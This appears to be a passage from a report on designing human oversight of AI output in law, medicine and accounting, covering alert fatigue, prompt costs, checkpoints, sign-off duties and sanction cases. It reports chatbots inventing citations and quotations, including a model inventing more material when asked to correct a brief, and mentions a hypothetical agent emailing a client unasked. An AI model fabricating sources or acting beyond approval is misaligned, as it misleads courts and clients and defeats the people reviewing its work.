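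Many overrides are sensible. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts (32%) inappropriate. The largest group of these involved drug combinations that risked a sharp fall in blood pressure. When overriding an alert, clinicians most often gave the reason that they would monitor the patient (43.9%). Others said they would adjust the dose (16.9%) or that the patient had already tolerated the combination (15.7%). Clinicians chose these reasons from a menu, so they may have picked whichever was easiest to select.

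The kidney study suggests *alert fatigue* as one cause of the high override rate. People who see many warnings that don't matter pay less attention to all warnings, including the few that matter. Doctors overrode alerts less often for very ill patients, which suggests that they don't ignore alerts completely, but they still overrode more than half of the alerts for those patients.

Override rates alone can't show whether removing alerts makes doctors pay more attention to the rest, but a simple calculation shows why it might. Suppose a doctor gets 200 alerts a week, 20 of which matter, and has time to consider 60. If she can't tell in advance which ones matter, she will consider about 6 of the 20. If the hospital removes 120 trivial alerts, she can consider 60 of the remaining 80, including about 15 of the 20 that matter.

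If the hospital removes 5 important alerts by mistake, she will reach about 11, which is still an improvement, but she will never see the 5 it removed. Ranking the alerts avoids that loss because the system interrupts her only for the most dangerous combinations and lists the rest beside the order. The calculation assumes she keeps considering 60 alerts a week, which a hospital would need to check.

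### Deciding where to put friction

A prompt is worth adding if the errors it prevents would cost more than the prompt does. For each type of item, a designer can estimate the chance that it is wrong (*p*), how much the prompt raises the catch rate (*g*), the loss from a missed error (*L*) and the time the prompt takes (*t*). The loss includes harm to the client as well as the lawyer's own time. The prompt is worthwhile if

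*p* × *g* × *L* > *t*

Severity enters through *L* and likelihood through *p*. Verification cost affects both *t* and *g*, because people are more likely to click through a prompt if the check behind it is slow. Designers can therefore place friction in four steps:

1. Have software check whatever it can check reliably, and interrupt the lawyer only when something fails.
2. Make the remaining checks quicker, for example by opening the cited passage beside the claim.
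3. Estimate the benefit and cost of a prompt for each type of item, and keep only the prompts that are clearly worthwhile.
4. Measure what people do with the prompts, and remove or redesign those that don't change anything.

Suppose an AI-drafted brief has 30 citations, 20 quotations and 100 sentences of routine wording, such as the procedural history. Software compares the quotations with the originals and finds that two differ. The estimates below are invented, but a firm could replace them with its own.

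| Item and prompt | Chance of error | Rise in catch rate | Loss from a missed error | Expected benefit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation: note what the passage supports before seeing the AI's description | 5% | 10 points | 40 hours | 12 minutes | 1 minute |
| Quotation that differs from the source: correct it or explain the change | 60% | 50 points | 10 hours | 3 hours | 1 minute |
| Quotation that matches the source: tick to confirm | 0.1% | 5 points | 10 hours | 2 seconds | 6 seconds |
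| Routine wording: tick to confirm | 3% | 5 points | 5 minutes | Under 1 second | 6 seconds |

The lawyer has to read the cited cases anyway, so the citation prompt adds only the minute it takes to write a note. Writing the note first gives her a view of the case to compare with the AI's description. The same prompt also covers quotations that match the source word for word but mislead out of context, so these don't need a separate prompt.

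The estimate should also include the time lost when the prompt leads her to reject sound output. If it makes her drop 5% of the sound citations, and replacing each takes 20 minutes, this adds an average of 0.95 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.95 minutes per citation. The citation prompt is still clearly worthwhile, but a prompt on a low-stakes item could easily not be.

Prompting the lawyer only on the citations and the two faulty quotations would interrupt her 32 times. Requiring her to tick every item would interrupt her 150 times, and 118 of those prompts would take more time than they saved. She would also form a habit of ticking without reading, which could spread to the citations and may matter more than the extra 12 minutes.

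Even 30 citation prompts may be too many for a short deadline. The designer could then keep the prompt only for cases the main argument depends on and cases where a citation checker flagged a problem. The lawyer would still read the other cases, but without writing a note first.

### Signs of bad friction

A 300-word passage takes over a minute to read at 250 words a minute. If a lawyer confirms it after five seconds, she can't have read it on that screen, though she may have read the case earlier. One quick confirmation means little, but if she confirms 30 citations in three minutes, the prompts probably aren't making her check anything. Slow confirmations don't prove that she read the passages, because she may have been on the phone.

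The reasons people type can also show that they gave the prompt little thought. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers over four million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of them, and the most common reason was "physician approved override" (43.3%). They typed their own explanation for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Requiring staff to fill in the text box would probably have produced more entries like these.

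If prompts and delays are badly designed, lawyers might paste the same phrase into every note, complete all the confirmations just before filing, or move the draft into another program to avoid the prompts. If they accept nearly every item unchanged, the firm needs to plant some known errors to find out whether the prompts are working.

Complaints are less informative, because people in the meal experiment found forcing more complex even though it reduced overreliance. A firm that removed every unpopular prompt might remove the useful ones. It should ask which prompts led someone to change the brief, and check the answers against the record of edits.

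## Correcting output and steering multi-step work

A lawyer who notices an error still has to decide what to change. Suppose her client wants an unpaid year-end bonus, and an AI tool writes a memo on how courts have decided such claims. The memo omits a case she knows, so she could add it. But if the tool searched only for "year-end bonus" and some judges wrote "annual performance bonus", it probably missed other cases too, and she won't find them by editing the memo.

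| Correction | In the bonus memo | What can stay wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the text | Adding the missing case | Other cases that the same search missed |
| Rejecting one item | Removing a case about a different kind of payment | The memo's conclusion, if it depended on that case |
| Changing an earlier step | Adding "annual performance bonus" to the search | Anything the tool wrote from the old results and didn't redo |
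| Reporting a fault | Telling the people who maintain the tool that it ignores synonyms | The memo itself, until the lawyer corrects it |

Editing is enough when the mistake is only in the text, such as a clumsy sentence. A mistake from an earlier step can affect everything the tool produces from that step. For example, if a tool misses a relevant case and then drafts a memo, a letter to the client and a list of cases for the court, adding the case to the memo leaves the letter and the list incomplete. A designer can reduce this risk by having all three documents draw on one set of cases and marking each document as out of date when the lawyer changes the set.

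### Changing the search

Guan, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research*, studied how five legal practitioners in China look for earlier decisions. One of them, a labour lawyer, said she had to run two searches and sort through overlapping results because a bonus had two names.

Participants demonstrated a search while thinking aloud and were then interviewed. They developed search terms, read possible precedents and recorded the useful ones, moving back and forth between these stages because a case they were reading often suggested new terms. They usually judged a case by its title first, then by the court's opinion, and read the facts only if the opinion seemed relevant. The results could end up in different reports for senior lawyers, clients and judges, so a poor search could affect all of them.

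Guan and colleagues object that AI legal tools typically let users control only the input and the output. Two participants wanted AI to suggest search terms but wanted to choose the terms and run the search themselves. One also feared that an AI summary would leave out a legal point. The researchers therefore sketched a tool with separate controls for each stage. It would suggest alternative terms, let the lawyer set how closely results must match, and show each case as a title, an opinion or a full set of facts. The lawyer would bookmark useful cases, and the tool would help turn them into reports. The researchers did not test the design with users, so the study shows where a few mostly junior practitioners wanted control, but not how they would use it.

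In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) tested similar controls in SMILY, a search tool they built for pathologists, who examine tissue samples to diagnose disease. A pathologist gives SMILY an image, and it returns similar images from past patients with their diagnoses. SMILY may match the wrong feature, such as a large area of irrelevant tissue around a small gland. The pathologist can then crop the image to the part that matters, mark some results as good examples, or move a slider to ask for more or less of a feature such as fused glands.

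The sliders change the search without retraining the model. SMILY represents each image as a list of 128 numbers, which works like a position on a map, with similar images close together. From images that pathologists had labelled, the researchers calculated the direction on this map, *v*, that leads towards images with fused glands. If the original image is at position *q* and the pathologist moves the slider by an amount *s*, SMILY searches around a new position:

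*q*′ = *q* + *s* × *v*

Directions calculated from 20 labelled images were close to those calculated from the full set. In a blind comparison, pathologists found more of the requested feature in 99% of the searches that used a slider. Marking examples worked in 82% of searches and had the opposite effect in 7%, sometimes because the examples shared other features. Moving a slider towards fewer fused glands sometimes unexpectedly returned tissue with no glands at all, until the researchers redefined the opposite of fused glands as separate glands.

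Twelve pathologists then each assessed three prostate images with SMILY and three with an ordinary list of similar images. They rated SMILY's results more useful for diagnosis (4.7 compared with 3.7 out of 7), said it took less effort, and all preferred it. But their diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions, and with only 36 assessments per version, the study could easily have missed a real gain or loss.

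Participants also rated SMILY as more capable than the ordinary tool, although the underlying search was imperfect in both. Control may therefore increase trust without improving decisions. A pathologist who keeps adjusting the search until it shows the diagnosis she suspects could become more confident in a wrong diagnosis. But participants also used the controls to test how the search worked and to tell its errors from their own. SMILY also let them compare images from several possible diagnoses, which could help a pathologist look for evidence against her first idea.

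### Editing AI-drafted clinical notes

An *ambient scribe* records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Doctors mostly correct the draft by editing the text before they sign it, and researchers have begun to study what they change.

Estimates of how often clinicians edit AI-drafted notes depend on what the software records. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edited most notes before signing and worked hardest on the section with the diagnosis and treatment plan. Some used only the sections they considered reliable. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, from a European health system, found no recorded edits in 138,196 notes, but its data did not include changes clinicians made later in the patient's record or show which drafts they never used.

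Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes edited by 73 clinicians in California. Of the 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests or procedures, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses, with some passages in more than one category. Only 7% involved style, such as tone or certainty. For example, clinicians corrected a hospital admission to an emergency visit and changed "due to" to "likely due to". Without "likely", the next doctor may treat a guess as an established cause.

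These figures don't measure how many edits fixed a mistake, because a doctor may also add details the draft didn't need. Guo and colleagues didn't have the recordings or check the final notes for accuracy, so they can't say how many errors remained. They warn that an error in a signed note can spread when someone copies it into later notes. For example, if a doctor corrects a dose in the patient's history but misses it in the treatment plan, the next doctor could copy the wrong dose.

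In an emergency department, doctors added 18,140 words to 248 drafts and deleted 2,274, according to *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*. This suggests the drafts were missing a lot, though doctors may have added examination findings they never said aloud. The count includes only gaps that doctors noticed.

The review *For the record* reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes produced by speech recognition. This result is encouraging for human review, but *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cautions against applying such evidence directly to ambient scribes. Speech recognition only turns dictation into text, while ambient scribes also interpret a conversation and can attribute a remark to the wrong person.

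Scribes seem to save some time. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises a study by Rotenstein and colleagues, who compared changes in working time among 8,581 American clinicians, 1,809 of whom adopted scribes. Adoption was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3). A doctor who saw 16 patients in eight hours would save about a minute on each.

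The saving is small partly because editing takes time. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Rotenstein and colleagues did not assign scribes at random, so other differences between adopters and non-adopters may also have affected the result. Any organisation that wants to reduce editing time further should check that clinicians aren't reading less carefully.

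### Corrections that change the software

After a doctor corrects a mistake in an AI scribe's note, the scribe may make the same mistake in the next patient's note. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, clinicians describe a Dutch-language scribe that wrote the stomach drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, or "plant care". If clinicians reported such errors, the people maintaining the scribe could test whether it recognises other drug names.

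A good report should include the input, the wrong output, the right answer and the version of the tool, so that the fault is easy to reproduce. Recording how serious the fault is also helps. In a 2024 pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians used a short form to classify errors in scribe notes as accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations or bias. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if left uncorrected. They assessed 356 of 7,545 notes. A form like this can help maintainers decide what to fix first, but the physicians could report only errors they noticed.

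Users can sometimes change the tool's instructions. In a small pilot described in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, doctors in training reviewed each note and then edited the scribe's prompt to improve the next one. The results were mixed, and the pilot was too small to show whether editing the prompt helped. An edit that suits one patient may make the next note worse, so it would be sensible to test a new prompt on several old recordings first.

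Accounting software can learn from corrections without anyone writing an error report. *Invoice coding* means assigning a bill to the right supplier, property and account in a company's books. *Learning from Accountants* (2026), an opinion piece by someone who works with the software company PredictAP, describes how the company's tool sends an invoice to a person when it has low confidence in one of these fields. If the person changes a field, the correction records that the tool's answer was wrong and what they think is the right one. PredictAP retrains its models on these corrections every day.

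If the software learns too slowly, staff have to repeat the same correction, but if it learns too quickly, one unusual invoice or one clerk's mistake can affect many later invoices. Suppose a supplier sends ten similar invoices, the software assigns them all to the wrong account, and a busy clerk corrects three and accepts seven. If the software treats every accepted invoice as correct, it now has seven examples supporting the mistake and three against it.

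Choi and Xie's study of accounting firms suggests this concern is realistic. The software they studied classifies transactions and gives each a confidence score. More experienced accountants stepped in more often when the score was low. Murray (2025) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* that junior staff were more likely to accept output even when the software had flagged it as uncertain. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* adds that accountants in general tended to follow the AI's suggestions on uncertain transactions.

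Changing the AI's category for a transaction helps only if the accountant's choice is better. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) quotes a pilot experiment by Choi and Xie in which participants with AI help classified transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. The AI can therefore be useful overall even if people don't correct it often enough. To limit the damage from missed errors, designers could train the software only on entries that someone has checked against an invoice or bank record.

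The accountant also needs to choose how far a correction applies. If the software has recorded a monthly insurance payment as rent since January, changing June's entry leaves five others wrong. The software could find the earlier payments and offer to correct those too. It should show her the list before changing anything, because one might really be rent.

### Asking a chatbot to correct its own draft

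In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, the Louisiana case about invented quotations, the law clerk's review caught problems in the draft, but the attempt to correct them failed. According to the judge's order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), the lawyer, Wilkins, asked Claude to fix the draft, Claude invented more material, and Wilkins filed the result without checking it.

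The clerk's review covered only the first draft. A chatbot that revises a brief produces new text, so someone has to check the brief again. A model asked to replace an invented quotation may invent another unless it has the original opinion. Wilkins could instead have opened each opinion and copied the right words, or removed the argument if the opinion did not support it.

A better tool would fetch the opinion, insert the exact passage and show the old and new wording side by side. It would also mark every other change, because a model that rewrites a whole brief can introduce errors into correct passages. The lawyer could then concentrate on the changes while still benefiting from the clerk's work.

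The judge praised Wilkins's honesty but fined him $1,000 and, according to The Straits Times, ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. Wilkins promised that "a human with a law degree" would check every citation and quotation before filing. The original process failed after the AI's last change, and the new check comes at that point, provided nobody asks for another revision afterwards.

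The problem may not have been limited to one brief. In April, the defendant, Lowe's, asked the court to widen its inquiry to the whole firm, alleging that the firm had misled several courts (Mealey's *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing ‘Systemic Issues’* (2026)). This was an opponent's claim, and one of the attorneys asked the court to disregard it. Still, a firm that finds an invented quotation should check other documents it produced the same way, including those already filed.

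### Plans, checkpoints and finished work

Some AI tools carry out many steps alone. Given the bonus claim, such a tool might define the legal issue, choose search terms, select and read cases, and write the memo. The lawyer could approve its plan before it starts, have it stop at checkpoints, or review only the finished memo, and different errors would be visible in each case.

| Error | Approving the plan | Checkpoint after the search | Reviewing only the memo |
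|---|---|---|---|
| The tool researches the wrong issue | Visible before any work | Visible in the results | Visible, but after all the work |
| The search leaves out "annual performance bonus" | Visible if the plan lists the terms | Visible if the screen lists the terms | Hidden unless she knows a missing case |
| The tool skips a database it planned to search | Not visible yet | Visible if the screen lists the databases | Hidden unless the memo lists them |
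| The tool misreads a case | Not visible yet | Not visible yet | Visible if she opens the case |
| The tool emails the memo to the client without asking | Visible if the plan includes it | Preventable if sending needs approval | Too late to prevent |

Approving a plan is the easiest way to catch a misunderstanding, but a sensible plan can still lead to bad work. Only reviewing the memo can catch a misread case, so plan approval and checkpoints can't replace it. Checkpoints are most useful for catching errors that affect later steps but don't show in the final text.

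The table shows which errors a lawyer could see, but not how often she would notice them. The experiment on execution plans doesn't establish this either, because its two sets of results contradict each other. Cai and colleagues tested controls for a single search with professionals, so their results don't show whether people would use checkpoints well in a longer task.

A rough calculation can still help a firm decide whether to try a check partway through a task. Suppose the tool chooses poor search terms for 10 memos in every 100. A lawyer who reviews only the finished memos notices 2 of these errors and spends 40 minutes repairing each. If she also spends 3 minutes checking the search terms for every memo, she catches 7 of the 10 before the tool continues, and fixing the terms takes almost no time. When she reviews the finished memos, she notices one in five of the remaining 3.

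| Per 100 memos | Reviewing only the memo | With a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that reach the client | 8 | 2.4 |
| Time at checkpoints | 0 | 300 minutes |
| Time repairing finished memos | 80 minutes | 24 minutes |

The checkpoint takes an extra 244 minutes and prevents 5.6 errors, or about 44 minutes for each error prevented. That is a good use of time if a missing line of cases could lose the claim, but not for a memo that nobody will act on. The calculation assumes that she reads the search terms. If the tool stopped after every step, she might start approving steps without reading them, as people do when they get too many alerts.

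Checkpoints work best after steps that determine much of the later work and before actions that are hard to undo, such as filing a document or paying a supplier. For example, an AI that keeps a company's books uses each month's closing balances to start the next month. In AccountingBench, a 2025 test using a year of records from a real software company, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of human accountants' balances after the first month (Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*). But a total can be almost right even if individual entries are wrong. If the software records $10,000 of equipment as repairs, the bank balance is still correct, so the reviewer has to check some entries as well as the totals before the next month begins.

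When the lawyer changes something at a checkpoint, the tool should continue from that point instead of starting again. If she adds "annual performance bonus" to the search, it should find the new cases, check whether the memo's conclusion still holds, and update anything else that depends on them. It should keep the quotations she has already checked and show which cases and sentences have changed. Otherwise she has to review the whole memo again, and may hesitate to correct the search.

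## Review by colleagues, sign-off and records

After a professional corrects a draft, a colleague may review it, and then someone signs it and becomes accountable for it. The signer usually has the duty to check the draft, but several people often share the checking. Errors get through when each of them assumes someone else has checked.

### What an American lawyer certifies

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is the main national guidance on lawyers' use of generative AI, but it is advisory because each state sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results" (quoted in Williams). Tests on lease summaries, for example, wouldn't justify checking a motion less, and for most legal tasks nobody has measured the error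 rates needed for this judgement.

The opinion is stricter about documents for a court. The lawyer has to review the analysis as well as the citations, and correct any misstatements, misleading arguments or omissions of controlling authority.

New York's new rule is narrower. Since 1 June 2026, Part 161 of the state's court rules has allowed lawyers and people representing themselves to use AI in court papers without disclosing it. New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) lets each court decide whether to add a rule on reviewing AI-assisted papers, and supplies a model rule. Under the order, the review duty applies only in courts that have adopted the model rule, although a notice from the New York State Unified Court System (2026) describes it as if it applied in every court.

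Under the model rule, anyone who uses AI must carefully review the paper and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Whoever signs the paper certifies both that the review took place and that the paper contains no fabrications. A lawyer who reviews carefully but misses one invented case has still certified something false.

The model rule doesn't specifically mention omitted precedents or real cases that don't support the argument. Lawyers' older duties still cover many of these errors, but a firm's checklist based only on the model rule would leave out the mistakes that are hardest to spot.

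Judges differ on whether the lawyer who signs a filing must read the cited cases herself. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reports that the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit wrote that a filing should contain no citation that "a lawyer" has not personally read and verified. That wording seems to let a colleague do the reading. A federal judge in Mississippi has quoted a stricter view, that a signer can't delegate the duty to co-counsel. Under either view, a signer who relies on a colleague's reading takes the blame if the colleague didn't do it.

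Some judges now require lawyers to certify that they have independently verified all their citations. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) describes a case in which the court fined a lawyer $3,000 and required this certification on every later filing in the case.

### Human oversight in European courts

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias (which the Act names), interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. High-risk systems include tools that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. A law firm's own research tool would normally fall outside this category.

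These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended *Article 113* to delay them until 2 December 2027 for the group of systems that includes tools for judges. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the Act has a grace period for some systems already on the market.

The same amendment weakened a duty already in force. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, explains that organisations using AI previously had to ensure their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", and now have to take measures to support it. A court that uses AI can therefore point to the training it offered instead of what its staff learned.

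Article 14 is more useful than a simple instruction to review the output, because it places duties on the people who build the tool. But the trial with trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that knowing about automation bias is not enough to prevent it. A provider that takes the word "effectively" seriously would have to test whether judges using its tool catch mistakes.

### What auditors and doctors have to record

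Auditors have the most developed rules on records. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, requires a file that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit could understand. It must show what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded, along with who did the work, who reviewed it and when. These requirements apply whether or not the auditors used AI.

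Suppose an AI tool marks 40 of a company's 10,000 accounting entries as unusual. The audit file should show someone unconnected with the audit which entries the tool checked, what it checked them for and what the auditor did about each of the 40. A note reading "AI review completed, no issues" would not be enough.

Britain's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025, including advice on documentation. It also reviewed how the six largest firms approve automated tools, and found that they did not formally measure the tools' effect on audit quality. A firm can therefore keep thorough records of each audit without knowing whether its auditors catch the tool's mistakes.

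The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, issued guidance on AI in April 2024. The federation holds doctors responsible for decisions they make with AI and expects them to be able to explain why they followed or rejected the AI's advice.

Those reasons may matter if a patient sues. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to judge a fictitious radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had found the problem and the radiologist had disagreed with it than if the AI had missed it too. They tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist if they learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

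*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which members of the public also judged doctors whose patients had come to harm. Doctors who accepted an AI's advice to give standard treatment were blamed less than those who rejected it. But when the AI advised unusual treatment, doctors who rejected the advice were not blamed less than those who accepted it.

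Both experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other. Still, the results suggest that a doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to follow the AI even when she thinks it is wrong. If a hospital records only that she overrode the AI, a jury would see the disagreement without her explanation. A sentence in the record, such as "AI marked a normal vessel, unchanged since last year's scan", lets both the jury and the next doctor evaluate her reasoning.

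### The Illinois case

In January 2025 a jury awarded $24 million over brain damage that two children had suffered from lead paint in a Chicago Housing Authority apartment. The Authority's law firm, Goldberg Segalla, challenged the verdict in a motion that cited *Mack v. Anderson*, a case that ChatGPT had invented. The Circuit Court of Cook County's order in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025) describes how four partners failed to catch the citation.

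Danielle Malaty drafted parts of the motion and did not check the cases ChatGPT gave her. She knew three other partners would review her work. One of them, a head of the appellate group, led the team preparing the motion. Larry Mason, the lead counsel, signed it. He told the judge that he had looked for typos and checked the facts, and that nobody expected him to check more than 58 cases. He planned to read them when he prepared for the hearing. His colleagues sent finished documents to his assistant, who filed them using a template that already contained his electronic signature.

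Malaty never told her colleagues that she hadn't read the cases, and nobody asked. The firm's policy didn't help either. It prohibited the use of AI without prior approval until 12 March 2025, and after that it required meticulous review of AI output. The review requirement was therefore in force when the firm filed the motion on 17 March.

Extra reviewers can even reduce the number of errors a firm catches if each of them checks less carefully because of the others. Suppose one lawyer who knows she is the only reviewer would catch 80% of errors. If three reviewers each catch 30%, and they miss different errors independently, together they catch

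1 − 0.7³ = 66%

If they all overlook the same kind of error, such as a real case with a false description, they will catch even fewer.

Opposing counsel reported in May that *Mack* did not exist. Mason then had 58 days to read the other cases before he appeared in court in July. There he said three times that the problem was limited to one case. Opposing counsel later identified 14 places where the motion cited cases for points they did not support, as well as errors in two earlier filings. The firm blamed AI for only two invented cases and did not explain the other errors.

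Judge Thomas Cushing considered the failure to investigate worse than the original filing. He ordered Mason to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500, and struck out two sections of the client's motion. The Illinois rule applies only to the person who signs, so Malaty paid nothing in this case. The firm had already fired her.

Mason argued that he could not realistically have read every case. Cushing considered this but held that a reasonable inquiry would at least have included reading a newly discovered case that favoured the client on the main disputed issue. He also advised firms to have the lawyer who did or actively supervised the work sign the document. This would give the duty to someone who knows what has been checked, but a lawyer who signs her own work still needs someone else to look for her mistakes.

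### Policies and borrowed signatures

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, both sides cited invented cases in their filings. The city's main lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently, and she had attended courses that covered AI. She did not verify the output. By her first account, the research tool was not built to cover Mississippi law.

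Lawyers from outside Mississippi need a local lawyer to appear with them. The city's local lawyer had let his colleague add his signature to earlier filings he had not read, and he learned of these only after she had filed them. The local lawyer on the other side discussed the drafts with her co-counsel but did not check the citations. Neither local lawyer knew that their colleague was using AI.

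In June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock fined the four lawyers between $1,000 and $3,500 each and removed them all from the case. Both clients had to find new lawyers, and the March trial had already been cancelled.

Williams uses *Withers* to argue that policies fail because they tell lawyers to verify without specifying how much checking a tool and task require. That is a real problem, but it doesn't explain this case well. The partner verified nothing, so a more precise policy probably wouldn't have changed the result. A filing system that required someone to enter the passage supporting each citation might have stopped her.

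After the judge questioned the citations, the other side's local lawyer arranged for a chart analysing every citation filed for her client in that court. The chart showed a fake quotation and other misstatements of law. It would have been more useful to do this analysis before filing.

Policies may still prevent many errors. EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* describes *Johnson v. Dunn*, in which a partner at the firm Butler Snow used ChatGPT without checking its citations, although firm policy had required written approval and verification since June 2023. The firm then paid outside lawyers to review more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. They found no other invented or misdescribed cases, so the partner's conduct seems to have been an exception. But nobody can tell how much the policy helped without knowing how many of those filings involved AI.

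### Judges' chambers and a consultancy

Judges' review can fail in the same way. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, issued rulings containing errors introduced by AI. In letters to Senator Charles Grassley that October, they said that an intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both drafts became public before chambers had finished the usual checks.

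In response, Wingate required a second clerk to review each draft independently and had staff attach printed copies of the cited cases. The printouts let him see that each case exists, though someone still has to compare them with the draft.

A judge's errors are especially serious because no colleague has to approve her order before it takes effect. The parties have to notice a mistake and ask her to correct it, or appeal. New York's courts treat general-purpose AI as unsuitable for legal research and writing. Williams reports ethics guidance that lets a judge delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment. Drafting and judgment can be hard to separate, because a draft already includes choices about which facts and precedents matter.

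The consultancy Deloitte made a similar mistake in a report that cost the Australian government about A$440,000. The report assessed an IT system used to penalise welfare recipients who fail to meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to publications that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. It disclosed in the corrected version that it had used a GPT-4o tool.

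The department kept the report's recommendations, which may have been sound. But a reader who finds invented sources has good reason to doubt the rest of the evidence, and a refund doesn't show which findings somebody checked. Before accepting a report, a client could ask for that information instead of relying on an outsider to find the errors.

### Whether human oversight can protect flawed tools

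Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that they rely on people for tasks that research shows people do poorly, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Green argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse, because an agency can defend a flawed tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and the agency and the vendor can blame that person if the decision causes harm.

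Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before it adopts the tool. The public could then review the proposal. Without that evidence, the agency couldn't use the promise of oversight to justify the tool.

The Illinois case gives his argument some support. Goldberg Segalla had a policy and four partners on the motion, but these did not prevent the error. Its lead counsel cited the policy and his trust in the team when he argued that he should not be punished.

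The best reply is that people can oversee some tasks much better than others. Green is mainly concerned with government algorithms, including some that predict, for example, whether a defendant will reoffend, which a judge can't look up. But a lawyer can find out whether *Mack v. Anderson* exists and read what a real case decided. A duty to check is reasonable when checking is possible, and making a named person answerable gives that person a reason to check. Removing the duty would also leave the client and the opponent with less protection.

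This reply works well for citations but less well for omissions, as when a judge receives a fluent draft that leaves out one side's best argument. It also doesn't address Green's complaint about who bears the burden. In Illinois, opposing counsel spent 59.5 hours exposing errors that the firm should have found. Courts should therefore keep the signer's duty but shouldn't accept a signature as evidence that a tool is safe. Firms and vendors should have to show that reviewers catch errors.

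### Telling the next reviewer what is left to check

A tool can reduce confusion between reviewers by recording what each person has checked and showing the next person what remains. The table gives an invented example for a brief that cites 58 cases.

| Part of the brief | What the associate did | What remains | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 supporting citations | Read each cited passage | Test a sample | Signing partner |
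| 6 citations the main argument needs | Read each whole opinion | Second full reading | Signing partner |
| 2 citations not found in the database | Searched under other names | Find the cases or delete them | Law librarian |
| Facts from the trial | Nothing | Compare with the transcript | Lawyer who was at the trial |
| Missing authorities | Compared with the opponent's brief | Search for other cases | Appellate partner |

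The partner can see that nobody has checked the facts, which a single "reviewed" mark would hide. Her task is also manageable, since she reads the six most important opinions herself, as Cushing would expect, and only samples the rest to see whether she can rely on the associate's work.

A small sample can reveal widespread problems. Suppose the 14 misused citations in the Illinois motion were spread across 14 of the 58 cases. If Mason had read five cases chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one problem would have been

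1 − (44 × 43 × 42 × 41 × 40) ÷ (58 × 57 × 56 × 55 × 54) = 76%

At 15 minutes per case, this would have taken an hour and a quarter, compared with 14.5 hours to read all 58. If he had found one false description, he could have sent the whole motion back. But if *Mack* had been the only bad citation, the sample would have had less than a 9% chance of including it. Sampling can therefore test the first reviewer's work but not replace it, and the signer still has to read the most important cases.

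The design also needs to keep checks current. If someone changes a sentence after the associate has compared it with the case, the citation should return to "not checked". The signature should apply to one version of the document, and an assistant should not be able to file it with a stored signature until the signer has approved that version. Requiring this approval would also have helped the local lawyer in *Withers*, who had effectively let others use his name on documents he had never seen.

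If reviewers can see each other's work, a partner who reads an associate's note "supports the sentence" beside a citation may simply agree with it. For the six main cases, the tool could hide the associate's conclusion until the partner has recorded her own. For the other cases, it could list unchecked items first so that she doesn't repeat finished work.

### What the record should contain

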